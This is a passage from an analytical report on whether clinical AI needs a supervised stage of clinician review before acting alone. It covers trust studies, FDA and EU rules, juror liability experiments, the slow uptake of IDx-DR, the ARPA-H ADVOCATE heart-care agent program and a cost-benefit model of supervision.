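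Trust in AI seems to depend on who offers it. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, studied patients and clinicians in neurophysiology, which tests the function of nerves and the brain. They found high trust in institutions but low trust in commercial AI companies. A patient who accepts AI advice at a public hospital may therefore refuse the same advice from a company's website.

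A doctor's involvement does not necessarily reassure people, because they may think less of a doctor who needs a computer. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) cites a 2013 paper by Shaffer and colleagues, *Why do patients derogate physicians who use a computer-based diagnostic support system?* Attitudes may have changed since then. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), which reports two experiments with written cases, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues still describe the effect of different forms of AI support on patients' trust as poorly understood.

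Ivashchuk and Hovornyan excluded patients who had doubts about the use of AI or whose families did. This is a reasonable way to respect patients' wishes, but it means the trial cannot show how many people would refuse care that involves AI.

A reviewing doctor may make patients more willing to accept AI care, but that added trust is warranted only if the review improves the care. When physicians reviewed drafts by Google's AMIE in 2025, they reliably corrected misreported facts but made the diagnoses worse more often than better. Their review would therefore justify more trust in the reported facts, but possibly not in the diagnoses.

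Utah could use its prescribing pilots to test how a reviewing doctor affects patients. Once a drug group no longer needed a doctor's approval in advance, the state could still require it for a random half of the patients and tell all of them whether a doctor had to approve their prescriptions. Doctronic already has to count how often patients ask for a human, and comparing that count between the two groups would show how much a doctor's approval matters to patients. Comparing later outcomes would show whether patients are right to care about it.

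### From trusted assistant to acting alone

Clinicians who trust an AI's advice may do so only because they can reject it. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, a survey of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia, 82% trusted AI recommendations and 64% believed AI would always need human oversight. At least 92 physicians must therefore have held both views.

In *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, one radiologist was "quite happy to use AI as a second sieve", but 13 of the 17 who answered the survey thought AI could not replace human radiologists.

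Trust can also depend on how sick the patient is. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, 75% of 57 acute-care clinicians trusted AI for stable patients on a ward, compared with 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. Caution makes sense where an error would do more harm, so clinicians who have seen an AI do well with stable patients may still be unwilling to let it act alone in intensive care.

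Clinicians' trust in TREWS depended partly on conditions that autonomous operation would remove. They kept the final decision, and the hospital's version raised an alert only after a sign of organ trouble, so they could check the patient themselves. They wanted new evidence before they would trust TREWS in a larger role. When Henry and colleagues asked what would convince them to act before symptoms were apparent, their answers included evidence from clinical trials and seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

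These studies show that clinicians distinguish between an AI that advises and one that decides. None of them followed clinicians from one arrangement to the other, so they cannot show whether months of supervised use would make clinicians more willing to let the AI act alone.

Supervised use can also reduce confidence in letting an AI work autonomously, and it would be a poor test of whether trust is warranted if it could only increase trust. Confidence should sometimes fall, as when dermatologists in Manchester found cancers that the skin-lesion AI DERM had missed.

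Researchers could directly test whether a supervised stage builds warranted trust by asking clinicians, before and after the stage, which types of case they would let the AI decide alone. They would then compare the clinicians' answers with the AI's measured error rate for each type. If the stage had built warranted trust, clinicians would become more willing to delegate the types of case the AI handles well and less willing to delegate the others.

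The test should include a second group of clinicians who never work with the AI but read the results of a silent trial at their own hospital. Those results might satisfy the cardiologist in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* who would not fully trust an AI until it had proved safe for the hospital's own patients. They could also reach doctors who never take part in a supervised stage, including critics such as the members of Utah's medical board. If both groups chose equally well, a hospital could build the same trust by publishing its results, without having clinicians spend months approving every decision.

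## Whether a supervised stage delays adoption, and what delay costs

While clinicians approve an AI's decisions one by one, patients miss any extra benefit the AI could have provided by acting alone. But something other than the supervised stage may be delaying adoption. The law may require a clinician's review however good the evidence is, or clinics may avoid autonomous AI because nobody will pay for it or take responsibility for its mistakes.

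| Cause of delay | When it ends | What patients get in return |
|---|---|---|
| The supervised stage | When the evidence is good enough | A chance to find faults before the AI acts alone |
| A rule that a clinician must review each decision | When lawmakers or regulators change it | The errors clinicians catch, minus the ones they add |
| No payment or liability cover | When insurers and manufacturers change their terms | Nothing |

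### US rules favor software that advises

A company can often sell software that advises American clinicians without going through the FDA. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, gives four conditions under which the law does not treat such software as a medical device:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
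3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

An AI that acts without a clinician cannot meet the last two conditions. A company that removes the clinician may therefore face device regulation it could have avoided by keeping one. The exemption requires that clinicians be able to check the advice, but it doesn't require them to check it, so a company can keep the exemption even if clinicians rarely catch an error.

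The FDA does not exempt software from device rules if it is used for urgent decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendations. For example, software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may be exempt, but software that predicts trouble within 24 hours may not be. The same concern could apply to a clinician who sees five or six patients an hour, even if none of the decisions is urgent.

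The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". The agency also does not explain how it will regulate medical chatbots for clinicians or AI-generated prescription renewals.

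States can relax their own rules. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, Utah's agreements temporarily waive or adapt state licensing and telehealth laws that assume a human prescriber. But a state cannot waive federal device law, and software that renews prescriptions without a clinician seems hard to fit into the FDA's exemption. The agency could still choose not to enforce its rules.

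A December 2025 presidential order directs federal agencies to identify state AI laws that conflict with national policy, and states with such laws could face lawsuits or lose funding. The order leaves states' authority over medical practice in place, and Sheppard Mullin thinks Utah's pilot may suit the order's pro-innovation aims. Later federal standards could still override the pilot's conditions, including its phases of physician review.

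### Europe's oversight rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risk, setting and autonomy.

Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each decision, so a medical AI that acts alone could probably comply if trained staff monitored its results and could stop it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

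Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices, so it cannot have forced hospitals to add a reviewing clinician, although some companies may already be designing for the rule. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment published in July 2026 moved the start date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028.

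A product lawfully on the market before the start date is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep selling an old version even when a better model is available.

### When jurors blame the doctor

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that requiring clinicians to review AI decisions also shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

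In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, more than 1,300 US adults acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* gives the share who held the radiologist liable:

| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
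| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

The same mistake therefore looked worse when the radiologist had overridden a correct AI finding. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead researcher, says in Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

Jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist when told how often the AI was wrong. When they learned that half of its alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for overriding its correct flag on the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the AI also missed the bleed, learning how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share blaming the radiologist from half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

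The order of work also mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 study by an overlapping team, in which 282 mock jurors considered a case involving a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% if they had also read it before seeing the flag.

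Neither experiment used a real AI, so there was no model to become outdated, though public attitudes may change. The jurors judged only missed findings, not cases in which a doctor followed AI advice that led to an unnecessary operation.

The results suggest that a doctor who doubts an AI's alarm is legally safer going along with it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. In a supervised stage, fear of lawsuits could also raise the agreement rate and hide the faults that reviewers are supposed to find. Having clinicians record their own answer first would help with both problems, but they would have to look at each case twice.

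### Responsibility and the quality of review

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu found no sign that holding doctors fully responsible made them better at checking the AI. Such an improvement would have made full responsibility easier to defend. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they randomized 105 licensed physicians to four ways of allocating responsibility and analyzed the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed 10 written cases, saw the diagnosis and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could then revise their answer if it differed from the model's.

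One group received no statement about responsibility. Other groups were told either that the physician was fully responsible or that responsibility was shared equally. In the "dynamic" group, reminders about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No special statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
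| Fully the physician's | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group scored 12.5 percentage points higher than the group with no statement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The full-responsibility group scored almost the same as the group with no statement, though the interval ran from 9 points lower to 10 points higher. The shared-responsibility group's low score could be due to chance, but those physicians' confidence was clearly a worse guide to their accuracy.

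It is hard to explain why the final scores of the shared and dynamic groups were 22 points apart, since physicians in both groups agreed with the AI and revised their answers about equally often. With only 24 physicians in each group, someone should repeat the trial before a hospital relies on it. The participants also knew that they could not harm a patient or be sued.

Models newer than GPT-5.2 would probably give better advice, so accepting it would be safer. It would still be unclear whether legal responsibility makes doctors check more carefully. If the dynamic result holds up, hospitals could get most of the benefit by changing what appears on the screen, without waiting for the law to change.

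### IDx-DR's slow spread

In 2018, the FDA cleared IDx-DR, an AI test for diabetic eye disease, to act without supervision. Its manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement. If supervision and liability were the only obstacles to adoption, IDx-DR should have spread quickly.

The available figures suggest that it did not. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes a study of nearly 5 million patients with diabetes at 62 US health care organizations. The study counted bills under the code for AI eye exams, which covers IDx-DR and its competitors. From 2021 to 2023, 3,440 patients had such an exam, or 0.09% of those with diabetes by the study's count. Use went from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023.

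Billing codes miss some exams, and the patients in the study were not a nationally representative sample. The manufacturer reports that IDx-DR is in more than 1,000 clinics, so the 0.09% figure may be too low. The lack of growth is harder to dismiss. Over the same period, the use of ordinary remote imaging, which, unlike IDx-DR, requires a clinic to send its photographs to a human reader elsewhere, rose by 185%.

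Payment is one likely reason. In 2019, Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, allowed $64.03 under the billing code for photographing both eyes and interpreting the images, including $25.68 for the interpretation. *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* recommended that clinics bill IDx-DR exams under that code. Medicare added a separate code for AI exams in January 2021, but it paid less. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code* lists early prices from $28.42 in Kentucky, which has one of the country's highest diabetes rates, to $54.51 elsewhere. The national price was $45.75 in 2023.

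A suitable camera cost about $15,000 to $22,000 in 2020. At $45.75 an exam, a clinic would need about 330 to 480 exams to earn that back, or about 530 to 770 at Kentucky's early price, before paying for software or staff. One group of clinics described by KFF Health News did about 700 AI eye exams in a year, nearly a quarter of which found retinopathy. A small practice might take several years to do that many exams.

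The American Diabetes Association's standards of care endorsed autonomous AI eye exams in 2020, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, and the exams also count toward a national quality measure. A lack of professional support therefore did not hold back adoption. In *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues (2023), who all work for the manufacturer, focus instead on how clinics fit the exam into their routine.

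The slow uptake probably reduced patients' access to screening. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial that compared an IDx-DR exam during a clinic visit with the usual referral to an eye doctor. Every young person offered the AI exam completed it (*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*), while 22% of the usual-care group completed theirs (*Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*). Much of this advantage came from doing the exam during the visit, and completing an exam does not necessarily save sight. Even so, the trial shows how much access patients can lose when clinics do not adopt a working autonomous test.

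### How quickly assistive tools spread

Like IDx-DR, most assistive tools in US billing records spread slowly, although use of a few grew fast. This makes IDx-DR's slow uptake somewhat stronger evidence about supervision.

Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* counts 2,582 Medicare patients who received care billed under an AI code in 2018 and 104,769 in 2023. Most of this use came from a few tools:

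| AI tool | Own billing code since | Medicare patients, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of heart CT scans for narrowed arteries | June 2018 | Nearly 100,000 |
| Detection of weak heart pumping from heart traces | January 2023 | Almost 40,000 |

Clinicians still decide what to do with both tools' results. The second tool reached almost 40,000 patients in its first year with a code, but Manatt thinks this was probably due to a Mayo Clinic trial. A well-funded trial that offers an AI tool to patients can apparently increase its use more than years on the market.

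Zhang, Jin and colleagues found in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* that AI services billed for people with private insurance rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. The tools reached only 8,272 of 16 million adults over the whole period, and three-quarters of the services were the heart CT analysis. These tools serve different patients from IDx-DR, so the figures cannot fairly compare assistive and autonomous AI, but they do show that keeping a clinician in charge does not guarantee fast adoption.

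AI that needs no billing code or special equipment can spread much faster. A doctor can open a chatbot without waiting for an insurer, while a clinic has to buy a camera before it can offer an AI eye exam. The two GPT-4 trials that used the same written cases took place about a year apart, and far fewer physicians in the second had never used generative AI.

Payers still cover only some clinical AI. In AMA's *CPT codes offer language to report AI-enabled health services*, an AMA official calls the payment landscape for AI "unsettled—if somewhat nonexistent". Medicare has since begun to pay for AI that looks for signs of disease in existing heart and lung CT scans, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health systems are exploring AI-powered opportunistic screening*. If use of that AI rises sharply while supervision rules stay the same, that will be further evidence that lack of payment was holding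 back adoption.

### ADVOCATE, a planned route to autonomous care

The US government is now trying to address regulation, payment and evidence together. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding a program called ADVOCATE, meant to produce the first FDA-authorized AI agent for heart care. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. The agent would talk to patients between visits, adjust their prescriptions for conditions such as heart failure and high blood pressure, and call in the clinical team when needed.

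Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* notes that the FDA had previously approved only predictive AI, not generative AI. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, will build competing agents. In Updoc's design, the AI talks to the patient, but each action must pass rules written by clinicians before it happens.

Stanford University will build a second AI to supervise these agents and decide whether each action can go ahead or needs a clinician. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) states that the aim is to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve AI output before it affects care. Health systems must still require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations, so the program is closer to delegation than to full autonomy.

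The solicitation sets out 39 months of work:

| Period | Test | Limit on serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | Comparison with cardiologists on synthetic data | Below 5% |
| Next 12 months | Comparison with cardiologists on simulated patients | Below 3% |
| Last 15 months | Randomized studies against usual care | Outcomes include hospital stays, heart deaths and serious adverse events |

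A 3% rate would mean up to 300 serious errors in 10,000 decisions. That is tolerable as a condition for entering a closely monitored trial, but far too high for an AI that changes heart drugs without further checks. Safety therefore depends heavily on the supervising AI, which can watch every decision without getting tired but may miss the same errors as the agent if both rely on the same incomplete records. The randomized studies could test for this if clinicians checked a random sample of the actions that the supervising AI let through.

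Kaiser Permanente plans to run the agents in "shadow mode", a silent trial, before its randomized trials. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. This addresses one weakness of Utah's pilot, where the published figures came from the company.

The companies must apply to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts. Proposals were due in April 2026, so the deadline falls in 2028 or later. Most of the wait comes from building the system and gathering evidence, not from doctors approving each action. Several newer language models will probably be available by then, and switching models would raise the question of how much of the earlier testing still counts.

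### When the stage is worth its cost

Suppose a hospital is considering a supervised stage of *T* months for an AI that has passed its earlier tests and will handle *m* cases a month. There is a chance *p* that the AI is worse than the hospital believes.

If the system is as good as believed, patients would suffer *d* fewer harms per case with the AI acting alone than under supervision. The stage then delays that benefit. If the system has a fault, the stage has a chance *q* of finding it. Finding it prevents *h* extra harms per case for the *L* months that the fault would otherwise have lasted. On average:

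harms the stage fails to avoid = (1 − *p*)*dmT*

harms the stage prevents = *qphmL*

Suppose the AI handles 10,000 cases a month, and letting it act alone would avoid 2 harms per 1,000 cases (*d* = 0.002). The supervised stage lasts 6 months. A fault would cause 10 extra harms per 1,000 cases (*h* = 0.01) and last 12 months, and the stage has an even chance of finding it (*q* = 0.5).

If the system is sound, the stage costs patients 120 harms that the AI would have avoided. If the system is faulty, the stage prevents 600 harms on average. With a 10% chance of a fault, the expected cost is 108 harms and the expected benefit is 60, so the stage does more harm than good. With a 20% chance, the cost is 96 and the benefit is 120. The two are equal when

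*p*/(1 − *p*) = *dT*/(*qhL*)

which gives a *p* of about 17%. If the stage were certain to find the fault, it would be worthwhile whenever *p* was above about 9%.

The number of cases a month, *m*, cancels out, but it still affects how long the stage must last. In the earlier example of a fault in a small group of patients, reviewers needed about 3,000 decisions to see enough of that group. A service with 10,000 cases a month reaches 3,000 in nine days, while one with 500 takes six months. If a busy service can learn as much in one month as in six, the stage is worthwhile even when a fault is much less likely.

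| Change to the example | The stage pays if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The stage is certain to find the fault (*q* = 1) | 9% |
| The stage takes one month and is equally likely to find the fault (*T* = 1) | 3% |
| Clinicians are scarce, so autonomy helps more (*d* = 0.01) | 50% |
| Errors are easy to reverse (*h* = 0.002) | 50% |
| Errors are often permanent (*h* = 0.05) | 4% |
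| Later monitoring would find the fault in 3 months (*L* = 3) | 44% |
| Reviewers' time has other uses (*c* = 0.001, explained below) | 25% |

Where clinicians are scarce, the alternative to an autonomous AI may be no care at all, as it was for many of the young people in the IDx-DR trial. The shortage also means that supervision can limit how many patients the AI reaches. At three minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 cases a month takes 500 hours, the work of about three full-time clinicians. A district with one clinician to spare could offer the AI to only about a third of those patients.

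The hospital can often give the AI authority sooner and rely on good monitoring if errors are easy to reverse, as with an acne cream. If an error could kill the patient, as with a heart drug, a supervised stage is worthwhile even when a fault is fairly unlikely.

Reviewing also takes clinicians away from other patients. Let *c* be the number of harms per case they could have prevented elsewhere with the same time. The stage then pays only if

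*p* > (*d* + *c*)*T*/(*qhL* + *dT*)

If *c* is 0.001, the 50 hours needed to review 1,000 cases would have prevented one harm elsewhere. That raises the required chance of a fault from 17% to 25%.

The calculation treats all harms as equally serious and applies only if the AI performs better alone than with a clinician. If clinicians correct more errors than they add, *d* is negative, and the main drawback of the stage is the time it takes them.

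*p* is the hardest number to estimate, and a company selling the AI has a reason to guess low. For a system that has been tested only on past records, 17% does not seem high, given that the kidney ultrasound model failed completely on its first live cases. The estimate should be lower for a system that has passed a silent trial or, like IDx-DR, a well-run live trial.

Finding no fault during a supervised stage also changes the estimated chance that the AI has one. Suppose that chance starts at 20%, and the stage has an even chance of revealing a fault if there is one. If it reveals none, the remaining chance is about 11%, which is too low to justify a second stage of the same length. Requiring clinicians to always review the AI's decisions would nevertheless repeat the stage indefinitely. If the AI is sound, patients in this example would suffer 20 avoidable harms a month, or 240 a year.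 Keeping the AI out of use because it lacks a billing code causes at least as much harm if unaided clinicians do no better than clinicians in the supervised stage, and it reveals no faults.
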